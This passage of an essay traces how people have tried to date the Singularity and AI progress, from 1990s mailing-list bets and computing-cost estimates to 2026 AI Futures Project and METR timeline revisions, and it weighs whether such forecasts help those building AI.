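A few members tried to get the group to estimate a date. In March 2002 Finney described a betting claim he had created in 1996 to estimate when somebody would win a nanotechnology prize. He suspected that the winning devices would need nearly Singularity-level technology, or would at least show that the Singularity was close, so the claim served as a rough proxy for the Singularity's date. In its first couple of years, the estimates ranged from the late 2020s to about 2030. From 1999 they settled at 2020 or slightly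 earlier, and when he wrote, the estimate was 2018.

Betting has an advantage over argument here because anyone who thinks the figure is wrong can gain by correcting it. It shows that people who are each unsure can together produce a single number, but they may not know anything about the date. The estimate moved about ten years closer in six years, and 2018 passed without Drexler's machines.

The same month, Hales (2002), in *I've decided when the Singularity will occur*, chose 21 December 2012, the end of the Mayan calendar. He set the time at 4 p.m. "Mayan standard time" so everybody could leave work early for the party. The schedule Yudkowsky hoped for in 1999 was just as exact, with the Singularity at two in the afternoon.

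### An estimate from the price of computing

A more serious attempt appeared on SL4 in January 2003, under the subject line "Dating TEOTWAWKI", an abbreviation of "the end of the world as we know it". Dani Eder, a member of the list, reasoned from economics. He looked for the point at which computing power became cheaper than brain power for general design work. A machine that did the work of one human design engineer around the clock would be worth about $3 million, he estimated. Published guesses put the brain's power anywhere between 100 and 100,000 teraflops, a teraflop being a trillion arithmetic operations a second. The price at which the machine pays for itself is therefore

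$3,000,000 ÷ 100 = $30,000 per teraflop

if the brain is as simple as the lowest guess, and

$3,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = $30 per teraflop

if it is as complex as the highest. Eder thought that prices would reach these levels in five to twenty years. He added seven years for people to put the machines to good use, and arrived at 2015 to 2030.

This calculation is a better answer to Lias than Leitl's curve, because it shows how a large uncertainty about the brain can lead to a small uncertainty about the date. Eder's two guesses about the brain differ by a factor of a thousand, but the resulting dates are only fifteen years apart. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so his figures imply that the price of computing halves every eighteen months. As long as that continues, a tenfold error about the brain shifts the forecast by about five years.

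The result depends heavily on that rate. If the price took three years to halve, the two thresholds would be ten and forty years away, and the same method would give 2020 to 2050.

Michael LaTorra (2003), in *RE: Dating TEOTWAWKI*, thought that the economic reasoning seemed sound but that the inputs were too uncertain to help much in fixing a range. The uncertain inputs he named were the brain's computing power, the cost of computing and the time needed to deploy the machines. He suggested that the next generation of machines might take much less time to raise productivity than personal computers had. If they took two years instead of seven, Eder's range would become 2010 to 2025.

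LaTorra considered a new article in *Scientific American* a useful indicator. In it, John Koza, Martin Keane and Matthew Streeter described programs that evolved electronic circuits by a process modelled on natural selection. The programs ran on a cluster of 1,000 Pentium chips. They had duplicated fifteen patented inventions, six of them patented since January 2000, and had produced a new controller that the researchers were trying to patent.

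The article is relevant to a gap in Eder's estimate. Cheap computing power replaces an engineer only if somebody has written a program that can do an engineer's work, and the price per teraflop doesn't show whether anyone has. A machine that already does some design work is direct evidence about the software. LaTorra did not use this evidence to estimate a date, though, and he did not claim that dates were useless to builders. He complained only that Eder's figures were too loose.

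### Prediction in place of action

Even if the estimates improved and everybody agreed on a good range, they might not help builders if people who ask when the Singularity will come stop asking how to cause it. In June 1999, in a discussion of a project to draw up a timeline to 2020, Yudkowsky remarked that "the futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals", and thought this might be the whole difference between them. In the same message he said he had just started to map a path from the software industry of the day to a superhuman AI. He objected to looking at the future as a spectator, but he cannot have meant that a Singularitarian should avoid dates altogether, because within months he was attaching dates to the path.

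Yudkowsky stated this objection more precisely in his plan of 2000. He inferred from his rule for choosing between actions that the absolute probability of an outcome does not matter to a planner, only how much an action changes it. Raising the chance of a Singularity from 10% to 15% is worth exactly as much as raising it from 80% to 85%, so a forecast that the chance is 80% does not help a builder decide what to do.

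The two numbers are less independent than this suggests, because the probability limits how much anyone can raise it. If the chance is already 99%, nobody can add more than one percentage point. Someone convinced that the Singularity will arrive on schedule whatever anybody does will see no reason to work on it.

Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil was such a person. In June 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel defended Kurzweil on SL4. He said that Kurzweil was working to help people understand the Singularity, and that part of the motive was surely to nudge it in a better direction, one less polluted by fear and incomprehension. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil was interested only in predicting the event, and had responded with "blank incomprehension" whenever Yudkowsky raised the idea of influencing it.

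Yudkowsky blamed the way Kurzweil argued. Kurzweil wanted to convince audiences that the Singularity was inevitable and would be good for them. If doing X would improve the chances of a good Singularity, the chances are worse without X, and an opponent can use this to attack the claim of inevitability. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil therefore argued against every such X. For instance, he maintained that AI would come from copying the structure of the brain. A general understanding of intelligence might produce it sooner, but Kurzweil would not defend that possibility, because it was harder to explain on television and the argument for inevitability did not need it.

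Yudkowsky also found that superhuman minds had no effect on Kurzweil's schedule. In an online chat with Vinge, Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI in 2029, and shortly afterwards he said the Singularity would start to "tear the fabric of human understanding" in 2040 at the earliest. At a Foresight Institute gathering, Yudkowsky asked him why AIs that thought a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil was using "Singularity" to mean ordinary technological progress, in which industry would produce superhuman AI as it had produced earlier goods and then carry on at the same pace.

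All of this comes from a critic who inferred another man's motives from a few conversations, and Goertzel judged the same man quite differently. The point about the schedule is stronger because it rests on what Kurzweil said. If minds a million times faster than ours would not change the date of the next invention, a few human programmers can hardly expect to.

But this counts only against forecasts like Kurzweil's, which gave a date that did not depend on anybody's actions. Yudkowsky's CRNS dates assumed that nobody intervened, which invites the reader to ask what would happen if somebody did. A forecaster can also believe that the event is certain and still work to bring it closer. In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) called the creation of a superhuman entity inevitable and wanted it to happen as soon as possible. He reasoned that if the entity turned out to be bad, delay would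 not save anyone for long, and if it turned out to be good, everyone who died during the delay would have died needlessly.

Yudkowsky conceded that Kurzweil was "probably a net benefit to the Singularity". A reader of Kurzweil might search for the word online and find the Singularity Institute, or might come to like the idea of superhuman minds and decide to work towards them. Yudkowsky called these benefits accidental and said that he could not ethically spread a model he considered wrong. He would give Kurzweil more credit if his next book urged students to enter the relevant professions, or if he put some money into modelling the brain, and Kurzweil could have done either while keeping his predicted dates.

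### Clemmensen's Law

Yudkowsky's plan included a rule he called Clemmensen's Law, and his own version of it was "Don't meddle". Its premise is that existing society is good enough to carry technology to the Singularity. Under the law, any "non-radical change is unlikely to advance or retard the event by much", and a radical change would probably delay it because of the upheaval, however efficient the new system proved to be.

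Taken alone, the Law seems to imply that nothing a small group does will make a difference. If so, the group should give up the project, and only forecasting would benefit, because a date that nobody can move is easier to forecast than one that depends on who gets funding next year. The forecast would also still help people make decisions about their mortgages and pensions.

Clemmensen was talking about politics, however. In October 1997 he had complained that the Extropians list spent too much time on libertarianism, taxes and welfare. Even if libertarians were right in the abstract, he wrote, moving to a libertarian society would take so long that events would overtake it. He did not object to refinements but saw no need for a revolution. He would rather have people predict the technical upheavals that came before the Singularity and soften them where possible.

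He based this on a date, arguing that the political and economic system would not change much before the Singularity because "there's not enough time, even if the event occurs in 2025". Anyone who expected the Singularity in 2300 would have no reason to agree, since political reform would have three centuries to speed technology up or slow it down. The Law is therefore a poor argument against forecasting, because it depends on a forecast.

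He had no such doubts about engineering. When Samantha Atkins urged the list in October 2001 to work on social and personal transformation, Clemmensen answered that people should advance the technology as fast as they could. He reasoned that humanity might destroy itself on any given day before the Singularity, so he wanted fewer of those days. He was helping to build a router for the core of the internet that could forward more than a petabit (a million billion bits) per second.

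This is one of the few plans from the period for which the date hardly matters. Suppose that the yearly risk of self-destruction is 1%, and that some piece of work would bring the Singularity forward by a year. If it was otherwise due in 2006, five years after Clemmensen wrote, the work raises the chance of reaching it by

0.99⁴ × 0.01 ≈ 0.96 percentage points.

If it was due in 2020, the gain is

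0.99¹⁸ × 0.01 ≈ 0.83 percentage points.

A forecast wouldn't change the work of a builder who only wants to go as fast as possible. Clemmensen could ignore the date because he thought that nobody could influence how a superhuman mind would behave, and he considered Yudkowsky's attempts to make it friendly misdirected. Someone who needs time to make the AI safe has more reason to ask how much time there is.

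Even Clemmensen, in his 1996 essay, wanted estimates for choosing among ways to reach the Singularity. He favoured a partnership between people and computers over the internet, in which people would set goals and recognise patterns while computers stored, searched and calculated. He thought better tools for writing software were the most cost-effective way to bring the Singularity closer. But he suggested that an initial project might list the alternatives and "assign time and effort estimates for each approach".

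He also noted that if his partnership was achievable soon, research in every other field was a waste, because the partnership would discover within an hour whatever humanity could discover in the next five years. How far anyone should act on that reasoning depends on how soon the partnership could be achieved. A cancer researcher who abandoned her work for a Singularity sixty years away would be making a terrible mistake.

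Clemmensen did not base his own date, 2006, on such a study. In January 2002 he called it "arbitrary". He had predicted in 1996 that the Singularity would come within ten years, and he had kept to that prediction. He thought the date "not completely ridiculous", partly because other people who changed their predictions kept moving them earlier. He also described a model in which the world's computers formed a base that lacked only a single breakthrough. As the base improved, the breakthrough needed would become smaller, and an individual or a small group could then bring about the Singularity without warning.

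If this model is right, small efforts can matter enormously, and the date is nearly impossible to forecast because it depends on who has the right idea and when. The model gives builders reason to keep working while distrusting every predicted date, including 2006.

Yudkowsky had already explained why a small group might speed up one technology and not another. In September 1999 Bryan Moss, a member of the Extropians list, compared the gap between existing software and AI to the gap between ordinary desktop computers and quantum ones. Yudkowsky agreed that the gaps were the same size, and gave 2020 as the date for both superhuman AI and desktop quantum computers if progress continued at its current rate. But he thought that speeding up AI took little more than a desktop computer and a compiler, the program that turns code into something a machine can run. Because the two dates were the same,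 a builder who compared only them would have had no reason to choose one technology over the other.

### Better uses of the time

By 2006 Yudkowsky had largely lost interest in arguing about dates. In May, Bob Seidensticker asked him on SL4 what to do about irresponsible predictions that the public believed. Yudkowsky replied that he could not repair popular futurism unless he spent his life on it, and that he had "larger fish to fry". He wrote that building an AI was not easy, but that it would be easier than getting people "to stop trying to predict AI's arrival time".

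The joke is about the trouble of correcting other people, and a builder could agree with it while keeping a private estimate. Yudkowsky's argument against detailed forecasts goes further. It concerns the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. He described several experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one, professional forecasters judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group judged the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario included the first group's.

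The mistake persists when people have money at stake. In another experiment, 125 students bet on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They could choose red-green-red-red-red, or the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can appear only when the shorter one does, and it is two-thirds as likely. Yet 65% of the students preferred it because its mix of colors looked more like the die's. When the experimenters explained this, 76% agreed and switched.

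In futurism, the rule means that each added detail makes a story less probable, though often more convincing. A forecast that depends on five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, has a 33% chance of coming true. Yudkowsky thought that Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* contained "far, far too many details to be true". He argued, for example, that somebody was more likely to create AI than to create it by reverse-engineering the brain. He still regarded Kurzweil as a serious and honest futurist, and admitted that he ought to show that some particular detail was wrong, because otherwise one could make the same complaint about a detailed physics textbook.

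The conjunction rule does not show that Kurzweil's dates were too early. For any year, say 2029,

P(AI by 2029) ≥ P(AI by 2029, achieved by copying the brain).

A reader who accepts a 30% chance that AI will arrive by a given year through a particular route must accept at least a 30% chance that it will arrive by that year, since there may be other routes. Removing doubtful details from a forecast therefore cannot lower the probability of AI by that date. Yudkowsky objected mainly to the explanations, and said he found the predictions attached to them probable, at least as vaguely stated. Readers may believe a story too readily because it is vivid, and then have little reason to accept the date once they stop believing the story.

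He applied the lesson to himself. He wrote that he had become aware of the research on such biases only in 2003, and "had to throw out all my futurism from previous years and start over". That included every date he had published by then, among them the 2005 to 2020 range he had given on the Extropians list in January 2002. Whether or not those estimates had helped him plan, he no longer trusted how he had reached them. But his decision to start over suggests he didn't think all forecasting was worthless.

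The same post contains a better reason for builders to do without exact forecasts. Yudkowsky suggested that people might pay more for diplomacy to stop China from starting a nanotechnological war than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from any source. The defence would be more useful because it was less specific, and measures that made humanity harder to kill by any means would be more useful still. He cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the American government guarded particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster. In 2000 Yudkowsky had based his own deadline on one such scenario. By this later standard, he should have looked first for work worth doing whatever happened and whenever it happened.

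In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) explained why he had not chosen to spend his life on the Singularity. He wrote that researchers in his field often face problems that they can state perfectly but have no idea how to solve. They learn to look for an easier question that they would probably have to answer first anyway. When somebody asks how long the original problem will take, they learn to "hedge and equivocate". Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but even the best of their predecessors made progress without being able to say anything very useful about how far away the proofs were.

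In a comment on Aaronson's post, Mitchell Porter argued that Yudkowsky had already taken some of this advice. Yudkowsky had begun to turn the vague hope for a good Singularity into more exact problems, mainly how to ensure that the first successful self-improving AI would be an ideal moral agent by human standards. If people maximised some measurable quantity, one could define the AI's goals in terms of theirs. Human minds do not seem to work that way, which leaves the smaller question of how people make decisions. A researcher can start on that question without deciding whether the Singularity will come in 2010 or 2050.

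Aaronson had other reasons for staying out, and some of them depended on the date. The further away a goal is, he argued, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. He also thought that a few people should devote their lives to the Singularity, as a few should to asteroid collisions, leaving the rest free to do something else. If forced "at gunpoint to guess", he would say that human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away. He had worked on AI as a student, including on Cornell's team of football-playing robots, and came away thinking the field was exciting but very far from its goal.

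So a man who thought nobody could see the distance to the top had guessed it, and the guess helped justify his choice of career. AI has since advanced far faster than he expected. Michael Vassar, another commenter, found the guess strange even then. He could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

Yudkowsky replied beneath the same post that Aaronson had mistaken his ignorance for knowledge. He argued that no one could use Moore's law to predict when AI would arrive, because that depended on fundamental breakthroughs, which are very hard to time. But a person who does not know how to build AI, he added, will always feel that it is a long way off. Powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible both when they were a hundred years away and when they were five years away.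 In 2001 he had been nearly certain that the Singularity would come before 2050, but seven years later he told Aaronson, "We may have as much time as you think".

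## Whether the date can be estimated well enough to use

Yudkowsky's 2000 plan required dates accurate to within about ten years, because he thought nanotechnology had about a ten-year lead over AI. Lias thought nobody could estimate dates that accurately. Both argued from a handful of examples. By 2012 researchers had collected enough predictions of AI to look for patterns in them.

### Ninety-five predictions

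*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute compiled from literature going back to 1950. The database held 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range (rounded down), the year a predictor had given a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. He did not adjust dates that were for a partial AI or a superintelligent one, since the database held about as many of one as of the other.

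The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven fell after 2100. Armstrong and his co-author, Kaj Sotala, had reason to expect this from research on expert judgement. Experts do well at repetitive tasks where they soon find out whether they were right, and most people who make predictions about AI get no such feedback.

They also tested the old joke that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away. A predictor who picks that distance can claim to be working on something important, and will probably have retired before anyone can check. In the database, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) fell between 16 and 25 years after the predictor made them. That is a real cluster, though nearly two-thirds of the predictions lay outside it, and honest people could produce one too. Suppose somebody believes that the decisive idea could come in any year, with the same 3.4% chance each time.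 The wait until the total chance reaches one half is

ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.966 ≈ 20 years,

and it will still be 20 years a decade later if the idea hasn't come. This person is perfectly consistent, but a builder learns very little from the answer.

The paper's most striking conclusion was a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 62 predictions by experts and 33 by non-experts showed almost the same pattern, which suggested that expertise added nothing. Katja Grace later noticed that their published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The column they had used was one of eight recording how each predictor had arrived at a date, as she explains in AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Both men agreed, and Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, blamed a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data. A builder therefore cannot use the study to judge whether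 AI researchers know more about the date than journalists do.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found a similar cluster. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any collection of failed predictions will consist mostly of short forecasts, however far ahead people tend to predict. For example, a 1970 forecast that AI was twenty years away had failed by 2012, but a forecast of sixty years could not fail until 2030.

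The results argue most strongly against a builder adopting one authority's predicted year. They are much weaker evidence about whether a rough range would be useful, because Armstrong replaced each predictor's range with its midpoint. Vinge's 2005 to 2030 became 2017, and Yudkowsky's 2005 to 2020 became 2012. These single dates can't show whether the original ranges were wide enough. But the spread between predictors is a good reason to start with a wide range, and Armstrong and Sotala recommended "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any such forecast.

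### Dates and deaths

Some critics suspected that people predicted the Singularity for just before their own deaths so that it would arrive in time to save them. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau, who had influenced him.

Kelly's list of predictions gave a single year for each person. A critic who knew several of them complained in an online discussion that all the years he could check were misleading, some grossly. The list gave 2004 for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spread his probability over the whole 21st century and beyond. It gave 2070 for Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who had also said "5 to 500" years. Yudkowsky's year was the low end of a range he had since disavowed. Kurzweil's year, 2045, was his threshold for computing power, but he expected life extension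 and the emulation of human brains in the decade before, the developments that would matter to a man hoping to escape death.

The critic also thought the list wrongly left out people such as Daniel Dennett and Stephen Hawking, who had expected superintelligent AI only long after their own lifetimes. Anyone who puts the Singularity more than a century away has little reason to write about it, so a list drawn from public statements will lean towards early dates. In a later discussion, somebody added that many AI researchers who had lived through the 1980s bubble refused to give dates at all, for fear of raising expectations again. Armstrong and Sotala's database, which also came from published statements, probably has the same two gaps.

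Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on better data. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and the predicted date fell within five years of the expected death in only 12 of them (22%). If people had chosen dates at random within thirty years either side of their expected deaths, about 17% would have fallen in that range. Armstrong and Sotala rejected the law, and nothing in the email lists supports reviving it. Yudkowsky was nineteen in 1998, so a Singularity in 2008 would have come roughly fifty years before his expected death.

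Wishful thinking can also work in other ways. A young man who wants to do something himself has a motive to believe he can do it soon, and Yudkowsky had "Singularity 2005" on his T-shirts before he forecast 2008.

### Why a known trend does not fix the date

Moravec, Kurzweil and Eder had all tried to replace this sort of guesswork with figures for computing power. In a 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky explained why he thought their method failed. The dialogue is an imagined 1988 argument between Moravec, who published *Mind Children* that year, and a version of Yudkowsky who knew nothing of what came later.

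The imaginary Moravec works out from a graph of past progress that supercomputers will perform ten trillion operations a second by 2010. He estimates from the retina, the best understood part of the nervous system, that the whole brain performs about as many. He therefore expects strong AI around 2010. He admits that either estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, but says that even two such errors in the same direction would move the date by only seven years or so.

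The hardware forecast was superb. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, two years early, and AI did not follow. Yudkowsky's character objects that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power people have in each year, C(t);
- how much they know in each year about thinking and algorithms, K(t);
- how much computing power an AI needs at a given level of knowledge, R(K).

AI becomes possible in the first year when C(t) ≥ R(K(t)). Moravec knew C(t) well and treated R as a constant, equal to the speed of the brain. Suppose that with the knowledge of 2010 an AI really needed ten thousand times as much. At one doubling every eighteen months, hardware alone would take another

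log₂ 10,000 × 1.5 ≈ 20 years

to get there, and better algorithms would shorten the wait by an amount that nobody knew.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with his joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if that were exactly true, people could not use it to predict when the world would end unless they knew today's minimum.

The brain's speed also doesn't set a firm limit in either direction. A programmer who understood thinking very well might need far less computing power than the brain uses, because chips are so much faster than neurons, while one who understood it badly might need far more. In 2001 Yudkowsky used the slowness of neurons to argue for an earlier date, but by 2021 he was using it to show that the brain is a poor guide to the date. His later use is sounder, because the slowness of neurons shows that an AI could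 need little computing power, but not when somebody will know how to write one.

Armstrong and Sotala had drawn a related distinction between "grind" and "insight". People can forecast grind, such as the steady work of chip engineers, fairly well, but they are bad at forecasting insight. One of their examples of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They thought its age hinted that it probably would not be solved soon, though they asked for very wide error bars on such guesses. A mathematician at Anthropic proved it with the company's AI in November 2026, fourteen years after they wrote.

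Yudkowsky's objection defeats a forecast of a single year but is less effective against a range, because a forecaster can also assign probabilities to the unknown quantities. Suppose somebody in 1988 accepted Moravec's graph but thought that AI might need anywhere from the speed of the brain to ten million times that speed. Hardware that improves tenfold every five years takes 35 years to cross that gap, so the range would run from 2010 to 2045, or end sooner if algorithms improved. This is vague, but it would have stopped a builder from relying entirely on 2010. Yudkowsky's character recommends much the same thing to people who look for a more precise model and don't find one.

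Some evidence suggests that explicit models improve predictions. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five well-known cases and concluded that predictions from models were better than those from judgement. However, they found it very hard to tell in advance whom to believe. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, should by every reasonable measure have been more reliable than Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the field's claims from outside. But they were wildly wrong, and much of his criticism held up.

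Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined the evaluation group METR, built a forecast of the kind Yudkowsky was attacking, with a probability for each unknown. It became known as "biological anchors", because it estimated the computing power AI would need by comparison with brains and other biological quantities. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander on how her figures, and similar ones by Tom Davidson, have fared. They came close on how much money companies would spend and on the price of computing. But they assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was 200%. A thousandfold gain in efficiency takes

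ln 1,000 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 26 years

at the rate they assumed, and

ln 1,000 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 6 years

at the real one. Yudkowsky was right that ignorance of one factor can ruin a forecast that gets the others right. In this case the error made AI look further away than it was, the opposite of Moravec's mistake. Yet Cotra and Davidson had stated their assumption about algorithms separately, so anyone could see what had gone wrong and put in a better number.

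### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Present-day forecasters have an advantage over everyone on the old lists because they can measure machines that already do part of the work. The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, has published its changes of mind in unusual detail.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described how AI might overtake people by the end of 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its median, the date by which it put the chance at one half, was later because such forecasts have a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Several newspapers nevertheless compared 2027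 with the medians the group gave nine months later, and so exaggerated how far it had pushed back its forecast.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the past median forecasts of the group's members. Most are for the arrival of an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The oldest are approximate. For example, Kokotajlo's median for 2018 is based on his giving a 30% chance by 2040, and in November 2020 he was forecasting the date of a "point of no return".

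| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The revisions of 2026 depended heavily on METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long each task takes a human expert. A system's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes about half the time. Forecasters extend the trend in time horizons to a length they think matters. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. By this he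 means an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

He had two main reasons. METR's newer results persuaded him that the time horizon was doubling every four months, not every five and a half as he had assumed. He also reduced the task length he thought an automated coder would have to manage from three years to one, based on his impression of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, rather than on a measurement. That second change removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months. AI Futures Project still called METR's trend the single best piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would take over coding.

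Time horizons were already becoming hard to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled that in January she had expected the longest time horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR put Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. But METR had few tasks long enough to test such a system, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66. That interval spans log₂(66 ÷ 5.3) ≈ 3.6 doublings. At four months a doubling, a forecaster could not place the current model on the trend line to within fourteen months, and predictions about future models would be even less certain.

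By August the group had looked for alternatives. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite one would do. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up human programmers, subtract one, and assume that the result grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that this excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. That gives

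log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 ≈ 21 months,

or about May 2028. If AI speeds programmers up by only 4%, which Kokotajlo regarded as something like a lower bound, the wait is 44 months. If it makes them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the wait is 13. These starting points could hardly be further apart, and yet the dates differ by only about two and a half years.

Kokotajlo got almost the same answer when he repeated the calculation with revenue, and when he used the old calculation with time horizons. The group became "somewhat more confident". But Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs for all three methods, and the group acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that fit what they already believed.

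Within three months they had revised the forecast again, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from METR had spent three months inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. The group inferred from METR's findings that AI progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, which was the most aggressive. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Each gives a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

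Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. METR would not be surprised by an overall rate of progress from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, the August forecasts would need much less revision.

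The group also compares events with the 2025 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, an estimate they raised to 75% in July. By November they thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. A builder who followed them closely would have delayed plans during 2025, then brought them forward during 2026.

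Since August, they have stated that their forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. Yudkowsky's CRNS dates similarly assumed that nobody would intervene to speed things up. Both kinds of forecast are useful for estimating what an intervention would change, but they can mislead readers who take them as plain predictions.

### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind as sharply as the AI Futures Project did. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks it will be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

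Progress in mathematics influenced Patel most. In 2024, AI could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In the autumn of 2026, an AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel concedes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields, but replies that AI research hardly needs this. Proving one obscure conjecture after another adds only a little to the understanding a mathematician wants, but persistent work on well-defined problems is worth much more to an AI company, which wants whatever makes its models better. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, he thinks AI research is mostly grind, which machines can now do.

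Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median of 2040 for full automation. In a conversation with Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

They disagree mainly about what Erdil calls the software-only singularity, in which AIs improve the methods of AI research while the supply of computers stays the same. The better AIs use those computers more efficiently to make further improvements, and the cycle lasts long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, because he considers the evidence for it too weak. If experiments need more computers as well as better ideas, the cycle will soon slow to the pace at which companies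 can build data centres. In 1998, Hanson raised a similar doubt about Yudkowsky's self-accelerating computers.

Patel and Erdil disagree less than their dates of 2030 and 2040 suggest. Patel is dating the arrival of machines as good as the best experts, and Erdil the automation of all work, which could come considerably later. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's probabilities for the same event differ by a factor of about two and a half, which Patel reports neither considered a huge difference. Smart, well-informed people still cannot settle whether the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next two years is one in five or better than even. But in 2000, hardly anyone had a good argument for choosing between 2010 and 2060.

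### The early dates in December 2026

The Singularity has not happened. Machines can now do some of the hardest intellectual work people have attempted, and they are speeding up their own development, but companies still need human researchers and no machine matches the best people at everything.

Clemmensen's forecast of 2006, made ten years ahead, was therefore wrong by at least twenty years. Yudkowsky's dates failed too, though his estimate that other people would build AI by 2020 without his help was closer than any date that assumed his involvement. In October 2001 he gave a 90% probability to the years from 2005 to 2020. If he split the rest equally between earlier and later dates, he gave 5% to a date after 2020. Leitl's curve peaked around 2020 or slightly later, so he must have given something like 50% to a date after 2020. By that measure, events so far favour Leitl over Yudkowsky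 by about ten to one.

The forecasts with wide ranges or middling dates could still prove right. Vinge's and Eder's ranges both run until 2030. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI, which many people once thought absurdly early, is now close to the middle of serious opinion. Aaronson's guess of many centuries or millennia looks worse than any of these, and a builder who relied on it would have missed the chance to take part.

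Kurzweil's success is only modest evidence that his method worked. He expected researchers to get there by copying the structure of the brain, but they took a different route. His date was also 24 years away when he gave it in 2005, within the cluster that Armstrong and Sotala found. Anyone who guessed "twenty years" in 2005 would have done about as well, because people had been giving that answer since the 1960s and it was bound to be roughly right eventually.

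### Accuracy at close range

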